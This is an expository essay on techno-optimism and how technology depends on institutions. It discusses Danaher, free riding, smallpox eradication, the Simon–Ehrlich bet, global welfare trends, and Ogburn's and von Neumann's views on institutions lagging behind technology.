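# Technology, institutions and the case for optimism about humanity's long-run future

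## What optimism about technology claims, and why it depends on institutions

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad, now or in the future. It is common in industry and government but much less so in universities, where writing on technology dwells more on its harms. The philosopher John Danaher gives a classic example in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). In 2019, a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, about climate change, and Bezos replied that with ingenuity, passion and strong goals, "you can invent your way out of any box."

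Most careful defenders of techno-optimism make a weaker claim. They think the future will probably go well if people also improve institutions, meaning the rules and organisations that govern how they make and use new technology. Without those improvements, they do not expect humanity to overcome its largest shared problems through invention. How reassuring this conditional optimism is depends on how likely people are to make the improvements.

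### Technology, institutions and collective problems

Technology, in the narrow sense, means material tools and the practical knowledge needed to make and use them. Institutions are the rules, organisations and norms that shape how people act together, such as laws, markets, treaties and scientific peer review. Social innovation is the deliberate invention or reform of institutions. Some authors call the result "social technology", and the economist Brian Arthur counts organisations as a kind of technology. The historian Jon Agar and the critic Evgeny Morozov prefer the narrow sense. Both worry that the wider one is absurdly broad, since it would count even an institution that exists to oppose technology as technology. The narrow sense also makes it possible to ask whether technology is enough without institutions, which would make no sense if the word already included them.

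A collective problem affects many people, and no single person or state can solve it alone, or has enough reason to. Economists use the idea of a public good to explain why that reason is lacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the standard definition, which is that a good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. National defence and clean air are examples. A related idea is the externality, which is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Factory smoke is a harmful externality, while a beekeeper's bees produce a beneficial one when they pollinate a neighbour's orchard. Public goods always benefit some people who did not pay for them, so everyone is tempted to free ride by leaving others to pay.

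The temptation can be seen in a case where a radio station costs 150 to set up and two neighbours, Bob and Sally, would each get 100 worth of enjoyment from it. The station is worth building, since their combined benefit of 200 exceeds the cost. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. But if Bob is going to pay, Sally gains 25 by paying her share and 100 by holding back, since she can tune in for free. If Bob isn't going to pay, she loses 50 by building the station alone and nothing by going without. Holding back is better for her either way. Bob faces the same choice, so the station isn't built, although both would have preferred to share the cost.

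A rule can make paying the better choice for Sally whatever Bob does. Suppose an authority imposes a fine of 80 on anyone who holds back. If Bob pays, Sally gets 25 by paying and only 20 by holding back. If Bob does not pay, she loses 50 by paying and 80 by holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes penalties as one of several remedies. People can also remove the option of free riding, as when they fence a common pasture, or try to change what their neighbours want. Policing costs money, so even when a penalty works, the good costs more than it would if people cooperated willingly.

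Free riding is harder to overcome in large groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people cannot, because each tries to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Nations face the same problem with climate change, and all of them will end up worse off than if they had all cut their emissions. Agreement is even harder among living individuals, because people who are old and rich today will leave most of the harm to the young and the poor of the future, and so would not gain even if everyone agreed to cut emissions and did so.

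Knowledge is a public good too. Once the idea of a steam engine is known, nobody can easily stop others from using it, although the owner of a particular engine can keep others from using that engine. Inventors who cannot charge for their ideas have less reason to produce them, and patents are one institutional answer. Institutions therefore affect how much technology a society gets, as well as what people do with it.

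### Danaher's account of optimism

Danaher defines optimism as a lasting stance that good prevails over bad, or will. Techno-optimists add that technology plays a key role in making this happen. He means technology as a whole, since optimism about a single gene-editing tool is a less interesting position. Techno-optimists differ in how far they expect good to prevail, how confident they are, and how much they think technology contributes.

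| Form | How far good prevails | How sure | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

People can mix these commitments. Someone may think a splendid future barely possible, for instance.

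Every version of optimism about technology needs an argument with four premises. The facts premise is a claim about how things are or will be, for example that people live longer than their ancestors did. The values premise gives the standards for judging those facts, for example that a long life is good. The evaluation premise is that good prevails over bad by those standards. The technology premise is that technology, in this case medicine, plays a key role in that result.

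Critics can attack any of the four premises. People disagree about values, and some prefer a simple life to a larger income and more choice. Danaher suggests replying as the psychologist Steven Pinker does, with so many measures of welfare that almost everyone finds one they care about. A subtler worry is that people adapt to each improvement and soon feel no better off. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses this point to challenge hopes of radically greater happiness, but it has less force against gains such as longer lives and fewer deadly diseases, which keep their worth even when people get used to them. The evaluation premise looks the most vulnerable, and Danaher admits that it will be very difficult to tell whether good has come to outweigh bad.

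Peter Königs, another philosopher, thinks optimism needs no such line. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist, whether or not she has a view about the overall balance of good and bad. Moreover, people ask about optimism to decide whether to encourage or restrain technological development, and for that they need to know whether technology will make things better or worse.

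Danaher had considered and rejected this improvement view. If life were wretched and would stay so, except that everyone would get an extra ice cream each week, the future would be better than the present, but the forecast would hardly be optimistic. A defender of the view could require a substantial improvement, but would then have to specify whether that means ten times better or a hundred. Danaher thinks the least arbitrary threshold is an improvement large enough for good to outweigh bad, which is his own definition of optimism.

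Königs's full proposal also takes account of risk. His techno-optimist weighs all the possible outcomes by their probabilities and judges that people should prefer the technology to the status quo. He imagines a technology with roughly an 80 per cent chance of doing good and a 20 per cent chance of ending the human race. It would be cynical to call someone who accepts those odds an optimist, yet they satisfy Danaher's moderate form, which requires only that good be more likely than not to prevail. Königs's definition is therefore better here, at least where the possible losses include extinction. Danaher's still suits the different question of whether the future will be good at all.

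### Why tools are not enough

The technology premise faces an objection that Danaher calls the insufficiency critique. Tools take human labour and ingenuity to create, and many serve bad ends as readily as good ones. Few people would say that the nuclear bomb opened an era of hope, for example, so a forecast of more inventions is not by itself a reason for optimism.

Danaher accepts the objection but denies that it makes technology unimportant. Ideas change how people live when somebody turns them into working objects. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, sketched a helicopter but never built one that could fly. Danaher concludes that material technology and institutions are both necessary, but neither is sufficient.

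Danaher argues that a society that wants a good future needs three systems: one to generate ideas and let people exchange them, one to select the ideas most likely to make good prevail, and one to turn the chosen ideas into material things. He sees the problem in selection. Present societies select ideas through markets, democracies, science and regulation, none of which selects ideas because they make good prevail. He grants only a rough correlation between what is popular or profitable and what helps people flourish in the long run.

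The economics of public goods helps explain why. In a market, ideas survive if they make a profit. Profit depends on what buyers will pay, so a cheap process that fouls a river can be profitable while a drug for people with no money is not. In a democracy, voters choose what the majority prefers, and people not yet born have no vote. Even among voters, the economist Mancur Olson argued, small, tightly knit groups tend to get more than their share, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with free riding in large groups. Scientists keep ideas that they can test and replicate and that their peers approve. These checks assess whether an idea is sound, so the physics behind a weapon can pass them all. Regulators check whether a product complies with official rules, which helps only against dangers that the rule-makers foresaw.

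The four can correct one another. A regulator can make a polluter pay, and voters can fund a drug that no company will sell at a loss. So they need not do badly together, even though each has faults. But Danaher concludes only that optimism is plausible given "the right mix" of material and social technologies. This is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves open which mix is right and whether anyone will bring it about.

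### Smallpox

The smallpox vaccine existed long before the organisation needed to eradicate the disease, so the roles of the two can be examined separately. The English physician Edward Jenner showed at the end of the eighteenth century that cowpox could serve as a vaccine and asserted that it could eliminate smallpox from the earth. More than 175 years passed before it did. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history of the eradication, explains the delay. The vaccine spread quickly around the world and people were eager for it, but many governments could not sustain a control programme, and vaccinations often failed in warm climates. Through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, smallpox struck tens of millions of people and killed a fifth or more of them. A heat-stable vaccine existed from the 1920s, but it was difficult to make and few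 countries used it. The industrialised countries had eliminated the disease within their borders by the 1950s but had to continue vaccinating because travellers kept bringing it back.

In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed a global smallpox eradication programme to the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). The Assembly agreed unanimously a year later but set aside no special funds. Until 1966 WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field who worked specifically on eradication. Even so, Miller, Barrett and Henderson report in *Control and Eradication* that some 30 countries interrupted transmission during those years. Smallpox remained in Brazil, Indonesia, the Indian subcontinent and most of sub-Saharan Africa, with 10 to 15 million cases a year. In 1966 the Assembly voted, by a very narrow margin, to spend US$2.4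 million a year on an intensified programme, which began on 1 January 1967.

Smallpox campaigns before 1967 measured progress by the number of vaccinations. Several countries reported vaccinating half their population or more each year, but the number of cases stayed high because the vaccine was poor and supervision was lacking. From 1967 the new programme's target was zero cases, so staff had to find out where the cases were. They improved reporting, searched for outbreaks and moved at once to contain each one. Field staff in western and central Africa soon learned that smallpox spread less easily than most people had thought, which made prompt containment very effective, and 17 of the 21 countries there were free of the disease within two years. By 1974 the programme had set standards for teams to discover 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containment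 within 48 hours of discovery. No new case was to occur more than 17 days after containment began.

*Lessons and Benefits* describes much of the remaining work as administration. Assessment teams checked people for vaccination scars instead of trusting the reported totals. Cash advances let field staff buy petrol, pay rewards for reports of cases and support beggar families in India so that they would stay in isolation. WHO could not give orders to its member states, so its staff relied on persuasion, sometimes by going directly to heads of state. Organisation does not fully explain the success, because freeze-dried vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle brought cases down even in countries with unsatisfactory programmes. The last natural outbreak of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977.

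The eradication campaign cost about US$300 million over 13 years, while smallpox was costing the world more than US$1,350 million a year. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) puts the ratio of benefits to costs above 400 to 1. Eradication is a global public good, but on these figures, unlike Bob and Sally's radio station, it was worth funding even for a single beneficiary. Protection against smallpox cost the United States alone about US$150 million a year in vaccinations, lost work and border checks, so roughly two years of savings would have paid for the whole campaign. Barrett points out that theory gives no reason to expect free riding in such a case, yet money was hard to find and the campaign "very nearly failed".

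*Lessons and Benefits* offers a more mundane explanation. Governments and donors plan three to five years ahead. Patients are grateful for a cure, but successful prevention is visible only in statistics. In most countries, interest was hard to sustain beyond five or six years. Institutions can evidently fall short even when cooperation is cheap and clearly benefits everyone.

Smallpox was also an unusually favourable target. The virus had no animal host and no long-term carriers, its rash was easy to recognise, and survivors were immune for life. A campaign to eradicate malaria had failed, and even some national smallpox programmes succeeded only narrowly, helped by political luck. The case is strong evidence that a tool can go underused for generations until people organise to use it, but much weaker evidence about how often they will.

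### Hope and evidence

Another objection concerns how little anyone can know about the future. Danaher calls it the irrationality critique and considers it the most serious. Michael Keary has criticised climate modellers for assuming that technology will advance smoothly, when past progress came in bursts and sometimes by luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson likens techno-optimism to superstition because optimists, lacking reliable probabilities, act as though the future could reach back and reward them for the right attitude. Danaher concedes that predictions more than a few years ahead are dubious, but replies that pessimists have the same problem. That is true, but it gives nobody a reason to expect good outcomes. He adds that people can reasonably aim to preserve what is already good without relying on inventions they cannot foresee.

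His main reply is optimism based on human agency. He argues that it is reasonable to believe technology can possibly, and perhaps probably, play a key role in making good prevail. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on people acting together to choose the right goals, make the effort and build the necessary institutions. People who believe they can succeed are more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed. He concludes that people should cultivate this belief and act on it.

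Danaher's argument depends most on the step from belief to success, which he adapts from Lisa Bortolotti's *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (2018). She cites studies in which couples who idealised each other had more satisfying and stable relationships, partly because they came to live up to their partner's idealised view. But her evidence is mixed. Students who overestimated their academic ability felt better at first, then lost interest and self-esteem, and they got no better results than more realistic students. Bortolotti concludes that optimism helps when it sustains people's sense that they are capable and that their goals are desirable and within reach. A general confidence that all will be well can make them complacent.

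In a group of billions, unlike in a couple, one person's confidence adds almost nothing to the collective result. Hume's example of the meadow shows why size matters: two neighbours can agree to drain it, but among a thousand, each would try to leave the work to the others. Someone who is sure that inventors will deal with a problem has another excuse to leave it to them. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, a study of 23,395 people in the Netherlands, found that believing technology alone can deal with climate change lowered the probability that a person would give 1 per cent of household income to the cause by 18.7 per cent. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who expected technology largely to solve the problem were 28 per cent less likely to engage in civic action on climate and 20 per cent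 less likely to make major changes in how they live.

Both studies use surveys, not experiments, so other differences between optimists and everyone else may explain part of the gap. They also concern a belief that Danaher rejects. The Dutch survey would not count someone as a techno-optimist if they thought the outcome depended on building better institutions. The findings therefore weigh against trust in technology alone, but they do not test Danaher's agency-based optimism.

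Even if that version moves people to act, a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true. Danaher argues that belief makes a good future more likely but does not say how likely it was to begin with, so it may still be unlikely. Estimating that likelihood requires looking at how technology and institutions have developed and what drives them.

People who agree that technology needs institutions disagree about how the two are related. Some hold that growing knowledge improves both together, some that technology is advancing faster than the institutions that should control it, and some that institutions determine who benefits from technology. Others argue that certain problems have no technical solution, or that people should deliberately steer technology and reform institutions.

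## The case that knowledge and institutions improve together

The most hopeful writers on progress expect institutions to improve for much the same reasons that technology does. People learn from their mistakes, and what they learn makes them richer. Richer and better-informed people can run better laboratories, courts and health services. On this view, people were still learning how to organise during the long delay between Jenner's vaccine and the end of smallpox.

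The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave this view its classic form in *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* (1795). He wrote it while hiding from the revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest, and he died in prison before it was published. Even so, he believed that nature had joined truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken". Keith Michael Baker, in his 2004 translation of the last chapter, explains that by "perfectibility" Condorcet usually meant something more modest, closer to "betterment".

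The economist Julian Simon, the physicist David Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Jason Crawford have since rebuilt the case. The newest version, Crawford's *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, argues that science, technology and industry are good because they promote human well-being. He finished publishing it as a series of essays in October 2025, and MIT Press plans to publish a revised version, *The Progress Manifesto*, in May 2027. These writers emphasise different parts of a single loop, in which problems lead to knowledge, knowledge leads to wealth and better institutions, and these lead to more knowledge.

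### How the loop works

The loop starts with scarcity, as Simon explains in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, revised 1996). When populations and incomes grow, people want more copper, and its price rises. The higher price makes it worthwhile to look for new deposits, use less copper or find a substitute. Many searchers fail, at their own expense, but eventually some succeed. Simon claims that the price then ends up lower than before the shortage. The search also produces knowledge that people keep after the shortage ends.

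Substitution is possible because people usually want what a material does, not the material itself. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch recalls an argument from the 1970s that colour television had no future because the red dots on the screen needed europium, a rare element, and known reserves would last for only a few hundred million more sets. Engineers have since found other ways to make the red dots.

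Since knowledge is a public good, everyone can use what Simon's searchers learn. Condorcet noticed that knowledge also becomes easier to learn. Teachers find simpler ways to explain discoveries that once took a genius to make, so each generation can start further ahead. Condorcet guessed that even in the most enlightened countries, barely one in fifty talented people received a suitable education. He expected wider schooling to multiply the number of discoverers.

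Simon thinks scarcity and talent lead to inventions only when inventors are rewarded for their work and their property is protected. He therefore calls a country's political and economic system the crucial influence on how fast it develops. He compares North Korea with South Korea, East Germany with West Germany, and China with Taiwan. Each pair began with similar cultures and birth rates, but the state-controlled economy did far worse after 1950.

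Deutsch argues that openness matters because all knowledge begins as guesswork and contains errors, so progress depends on people being free to criticise one another's ideas. He applies this to government, following the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that how people can remove bad rulers and policies without violence is a more important question than who rules. On this view, elections help correct errors, much as experiments do in science.

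Condorcet thought that the printing press had made this kind of correction almost unstoppable. Printed books reached whole nations at once and created a public opinion that rulers could not easily escape. He also believed that critics would attack every new error before it could take root. This was too hopeful, because printers spread errors as readily as corrections. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters, went through many editions after the 1480s.

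Insurance is a better example of new knowledge making an institution possible. Suppose half of all workers die ten years after they retire and the other half die after twenty. Someone saving alone has to put aside twenty years' income to be safe. If many workers pool their savings, each needs to contribute only fifteen years' worth, because the money left by those who die early supports those who live longer. But the organisers must know how many people die at each age and how savings grow with interest. Mathematicians had only recently learned to make these calculations, and Condorcet wanted to use them to protect the elderly, widows and orphans from ruin. He also wanted governments to count the effects of their policies, since nobody can tell without counting which of two similar policies does more good.

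A larger economy can spend more on research, which leads to better technology and further growth. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker adds that rich societies can afford schools, clean water and support for the poor. He regards governments, laws, markets and international bodies as inventions that people can improve by reasoning about them.

*The Flywheel* (2025), a chapter of Crawford's manifesto, uses the threshing machine, which separates wheat grain from its husk, to show how technologies and institutions depend on one another. According to the chapter, the idea appears in English royal documents of 1636. Working machines existed by the late 1700s, but few craftsmen could build them. One source from 1800 credits almost all the threshing machines in England to a single workman named Stevenson. The machines became common only around the middle of the nineteenth century, when machine shops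 set up to build steam engines could make precise parts and railways could deliver the machines. A medieval inventor would also have lacked newspapers to advertise in, a patent office, investment banks and any means of forming a company. Crawford argues that people developed corporations, research universities and venture capital because science and industry needed them, and that these institutions then sped both up.

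If growth feeds on itself in this way, it should speed up over time, and it has. Crawford reports annual growth rates of less than a hundredth of a per cent in the Stone Age, a fraction of a per cent in the agricultural era and several per cent in the industrial era. The early figures are reconstructed from scant evidence, but the economist Paul Romer has a simple argument that doesn't depend on them. Suppose income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown by 2 per cent a year for the previous thousand years. Income in the year 1000 would then have been $40,000/1.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about a hundredth of a cent a year. Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must once have been much slower.

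Crawford concludes that the progress of recent centuries continues a very old trend and was not luck. The acceleration is consistent with his feedback loop, but it gives little evidence of how reliably institutions respond to new problems.

### Whether solutions arrive in time

Deutsch makes the boldest claim in this literature, that people can solve every problem the laws of nature allow them to solve if they have the right knowledge. Suppose no law of nature forbids a physical change that people want, such as curing a cancer or removing carbon dioxide from the air, yet they could not achieve it however much they knew. That limit would be a regular fact about the world that scientists could state and test. It would therefore be a law of nature forbidding the change, which contradicts the supposition.

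The argument is hard to fault, but it does not show that anyone will find the knowledge, how long the search will take, or whether people will act on what they find. Bob and Sally may know that a fine would get their radio station built, but somebody still has to impose it. Deutsch himself says nothing guarantees progress. He thinks ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence had begun to develop open, critical societies like the modern West, but both were cut short.

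Whether people solve a problem in time depends on how quickly they find a solution and how quickly the harm arrives. Crawford's *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* describes a case in which the solution came first. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that Europe's growing population would outrun the supply of wheat after 1931. Higher yields could postpone the shortage by thirty years, but that would take 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year. Chile, the only large source, exported 1.2 million, and its deposits were running out. Crookes called on chemists to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for doing so, and by 1925 it supplied 36 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

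The wheat crop of 1931 was in fact a record, mainly because tractors and drought-resistant varieties had made it profitable to farm land that Crookes had not expected to be useful. This supports Simon, who would expect people to look for solutions in many places at once. But the conditions were also favourable. Crookes gave more than thirty years' warning, farmers would pay for fertiliser, and a poor harvest would have raised prices and encouraged more research before shortages became severe. By contrast, people already had a smallpox vaccine and would still have missed a hundred-year deadline for eradicating the disease.

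In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers and the journalist Stuart Whatley urge readers to reject overly optimistic views of how quickly technology can advance. Simon claims only that people "eventually" find solutions, and he gives no dates. As a general reason for confidence, he argues that humans must tend to create more than they use up, or the species would have died out long ago. But anyone able to consider this argument belongs to a species that has survived so far, whether through such a tendency or through luck. Past survival is particularly weak evidence about dangers that would leave nobody to learn from the first failure.

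### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. By then the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, disease-resistant wheat that helped Mexican farmers more than triple their yields, from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500. Farmers in India and Pakistan were adopting it too. The famines of the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, were far smaller than the Ehrlichs had forecast.

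Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on his views and let him choose the materials and the period. With help from his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet ran for ten years from 29 September 1980, as Kirchner recounts in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*. It was based on an imaginary basket containing $200 worth of each metal, or $1,000 in total. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. Simon could win at most $1,000, but his possible loss had no limit.

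The real price of all five metals fell. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich owed Simon $576.07, which means the basket had lost more than half its value. Many writers have since treated the result as proof that resource scarcity is not a serious problem.

In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested that conclusion by repeating the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. They conclude that Simon was lucky. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, and 59 per cent of the bets over 25-year periods. The 1980s were among his fifteen worst decades. As *The Economist* pointed out in a passage quoted in *"Betting the Planet" revisited* (2011), he had bet when prices were near the top of a cycle.

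Other analyses favour Simon. McClintick and Emmett, whom Kiel and colleagues cite, found that he would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and also a single bet on the whole century. Ehrlich can win most of the short bets and still lose the long one because each new bet starts with equal stakes on every metal, which favours the person betting on a rise when prices swing widely. Suppose $100 is staked on each of two metals. If one doubles in price over the first decade and the other halves, the basket is worth $250 and Ehrlich wins. If both prices return to their original levels over the next decade, a new basket with $100 on each metal also ends up worth $250, so Ehrlich wins again although neither metal costs more than it did at the start.

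The 98 periods also overlap heavily, so they contain little more independent evidence than ten separate decades would, and the data end during a boom in commodity prices. Meanwhile, the amount of metal mined has grown enormously. Human Progress reports in *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* that copper production has risen by 4,062 per cent since the early 1900s. For metals, the century as a whole supports Simon, although the decade of the bet proves very little.

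Metals are also the kind of resource that best suits Simon's theory, because they have owners and prices, so people can profit by relieving a shortage. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and no price rises automatically as it fills with carbon dioxide. Simon recognised that governments may have to make people pay for such damage, but thought they needed to intervene far less often than most people suppose. The disagreement resurfaced when he and Ehrlich discussed another bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed fifteen indicators, including global temperature and carbon dioxide levels, while Simon wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. They never agreed on terms.

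### The record on human welfare

The optimists' best evidence comes from measures of human welfare. Around 1800, by rough estimates, more than four in ten children died before age five. United Nations figures put the rate at just over 9 per cent in 1990 and 3.7 per cent in 2023. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73.3 in 2024. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. By that definition, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from more than 40 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent, or roughly 800 million people, in 2025.

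Progress has slowed on some of these measures. The decline in child mortality has been more than 40 per cent slower since 2015 than it was between 2000 and 2015. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise that year for the first time this century, after rich countries cut health aid. Life expectancy fell by more than a year during the COVID-19 pandemic but has since recovered. The World Bank expects extreme poverty to fall very little by 2030, because most people who are still extremely poor live in countries where GDP per person has barely grown.

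China accounts for almost three-quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty since about 1980, and its experience fits one part of the optimists' theory better than another. Growth took off after the government began to allow private enterprise and foreign trade in 1978, as Simon would have predicted. But the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power and continued to punish its critics. At least for an economy catching up with richer ones, the freedom to trade seems to have mattered more than the freedom to criticise and remove rulers, which Deutsch and Condorcet consider central.

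Simon himself noticed a limit to what we can predict from the record. A society can only once raise its life expectancy from 25 years to 75, or move from almost no secondary schooling to almost universal schooling. Future progress will have to come from other improvements, and past success in saving infants is only indirect evidence about those.

### Objections to the measures

Some critics think optimists choose measures that favour their case. In 2019 the anthropologist Jason Hickel challenged Pinker's use of poverty figures. He argued that people need at least $7.40 a day for adequate nutrition and a normal lifespan, and that the number living on less had grown since 1981 to 4.2 billion. But the share of people below Hickel's line had fallen from 71 to 58 per cent, because the world's population had grown faster. A lower share means that a person born today is less likely to be poor, but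 anyone who thinks each additional poor person makes the world worse has reason to care about the number too.

Other omissions follow from the optimists' values. In a passage that Crawford quotes in *The overlooked virtues of a crowded world*, Pinker defines humanism as "the goal of maximizing human flourishing". By that standard, the tens of billions of animals that people raise and kill for food each year make no difference to whether the world is improving. Someone who gives the animals' suffering much weight could accept all of Pinker's figures and still conclude that things have become worse. Averages also leave out risk. If people lived longer every year while nuclear war became more likely, the figures would show steady progress and miss the growing danger.

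Some evidence supports the worry that people adapt to each improvement. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that Americans as a whole had not become clearly happier since 1946, although their incomes had risen greatly. One explanation is that people judge their income against what their neighbours earn and what they are used to. If so, people's incomes can grow without making them happier. Agar and colleagues similarly advise people to temper their expectations of how much technological breakthroughs will add to well-being, even when the breakthroughs arrive.

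Pinker relies on later work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who had data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction tends to rise as a country's economy grows, although the United States remained an exception. Satisfaction depends on the proportional increase in income, so an extra $1,000 does about as much for someone earning $2,000 as an extra $25,000 does for someone earning $50,000. The treadmill objection therefore has some force against further growth in rich countries and much less against growth in poor ones. Satisfaction surveys also can't capture the fall in child mortality, because researchers can question only people who are alive, so a society that loses four in ten of its children could score as well as one that loses hardly any.

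### When institutions get worse

Welfare figures show that people are living better, but not that institutions keep improving. Crawford is as committed to progress as any of these authors, but he thinks many institutions have become worse. In *A playbook for the next century of progress*, he argues that institutions improved along with science for most of history, but that this part of the loop reversed in the twentieth century. One of his examples is the American law that requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of their projects. Early reports were less than ten pages long. Opponents of projects learned to sue over missing details, and each victory raised the standard for the next report. The average report is now several hundred pages long and takes almost five years to complete, which delays even offshore wind farms.

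Crawford traces much of the problem to incentives. Regulators take the blame when a drug they approved does harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. He cites a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration whose superior delayed the approval of human insulin in the 1980s, despite strong evidence that it worked, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. More knowledge does not remove this incentive, and greater wealth may strengthen it, since comfortable people have less to gain from a new product and more to lose if it goes wrong.

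His diagnosis is open to dispute. A well-known paper he cites on the rising cost of new drugs lists over-cautious regulation as only one of four causes, and he accepts that part of the increase was inevitable because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Twentieth-century regulation also did some good. Simon lists cleaner air in rich countries among the great achievements of progress, and Crawford agrees that governments reduced acid rain and lead pollution by pricing or banning pollutants. But the same decades also produced rules that mainly caused delay, and lawmakers have often found it hard to keep the useful rules without adding more of these.

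## The case that technology outruns institutions

Crawford thinks many institutions have become worse. An older worry is that even sound institutions change too slowly, because inventions alter conditions faster than laws and customs adapt. The gap between technology and institutions could then widen even if Simon and Condorcet are right that knowledge and wealth improve both. That would make conditional optimism harder to sustain, since people would have to build the right institutions before a new technology did its damage.

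### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn named this problem "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated material culture, such as machines, factories and houses, from customs, beliefs, laws and governments. He called the customs and laws that fit people to their material conditions adaptive culture, and argued that it lags behind material culture. When new machines change how people live, the old rules stay in force for years or decades, and people suffer from the poor fit. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that, in his theory, new institutions are "social inventions" that adjust a society to the change.

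Ogburn's main example is the treatment of American workers hurt in industrial accidents. When most people worked with simple tools, serious accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways made accidents common, but from the 1840s employers developed strong defences in court. A worker could lose his case if he had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if he had been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Many states later softened these rules, but in a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured still received nothing.

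Workers' compensation laws made payment almost automatic, whoever was at fault, and gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. To measure the lag, Ogburn had to decide when the country first needed such laws. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. If they died in accidents at the rate of his own time, roughly one per thousand a year, about 3,500 would have died that year. He concluded that the need arose between 1850 and 1870. Nearly all the highly industrial states had compensation laws by 1915, so the lag was about half a century. At the same death rate, accidents would have killed some 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

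Measuring how far a law lagged behind technology requires judging when people should have passed it. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how scholars received Ogburn's idea, critics attacked the idea as subjective, but it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while seeming impartial. This criticism casts more doubt on the exact length of the lag than on its existence, since the old law plainly served injured workers badly for decades.

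Technology explains only part of the delay. Germany and Austria passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain did so in the 1890s, although their factories were much like American ones. In the United States, courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Then, within about ten years, all but six of the 48 states had a law in force. Legislators can evidently move fast once they have a model to copy and nobody can block them, so the lag depends on politics as well as the pace of invention.

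Ogburn nevertheless expected lags to multiply. The more inventions people have, the more ways they can combine them, so material culture changes ever faster. Customs and social organisation usually spread more slowly than tools. He thought that unresolved lags might pile up until people swept many of them away at once, in a revolution. *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions an exception he allowed for, early Buddhist India, where religion drove changes in the rest of the culture.

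### Von Neumann's crisis

American workers and their families suffered under half a century of bad law, but the country could still correct it. Nuclear weapons raised the possibility of a lag that nobody would survive to correct, and Ogburn's idea had a brief revival when they appeared. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) recast the problem in *Can We Survive Technology?*, arguing that the world had become "both undersized and underorganized" for its technology. He had helped to develop nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission.

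Von Neumann observed that machines had become faster while human reactions and habits had stayed much the same. People had therefore used the extra speed mainly to do things on a larger scale in the same time, and businesses, armies and states had spread over more ground. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth they had room to expand, which absorbed the strains that new technology caused. By the 1940s the room was running out. Even the larger countries of continental western Europe had become too small to defend themselves. He predicted that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

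In this account, the size of political units lags behind the reach of technology. This lag is harder to fix than the one Ogburn described, because a state legislature could pass a compensation law by itself, but no government can make rules for the whole earth. Von Neumann expected the mismatch to extend well beyond weapons. He thought people would learn to control the climate, for example by spreading coloured matter on ice to melt it, and that measures in the Arctic might then change the weather in temperate countries.

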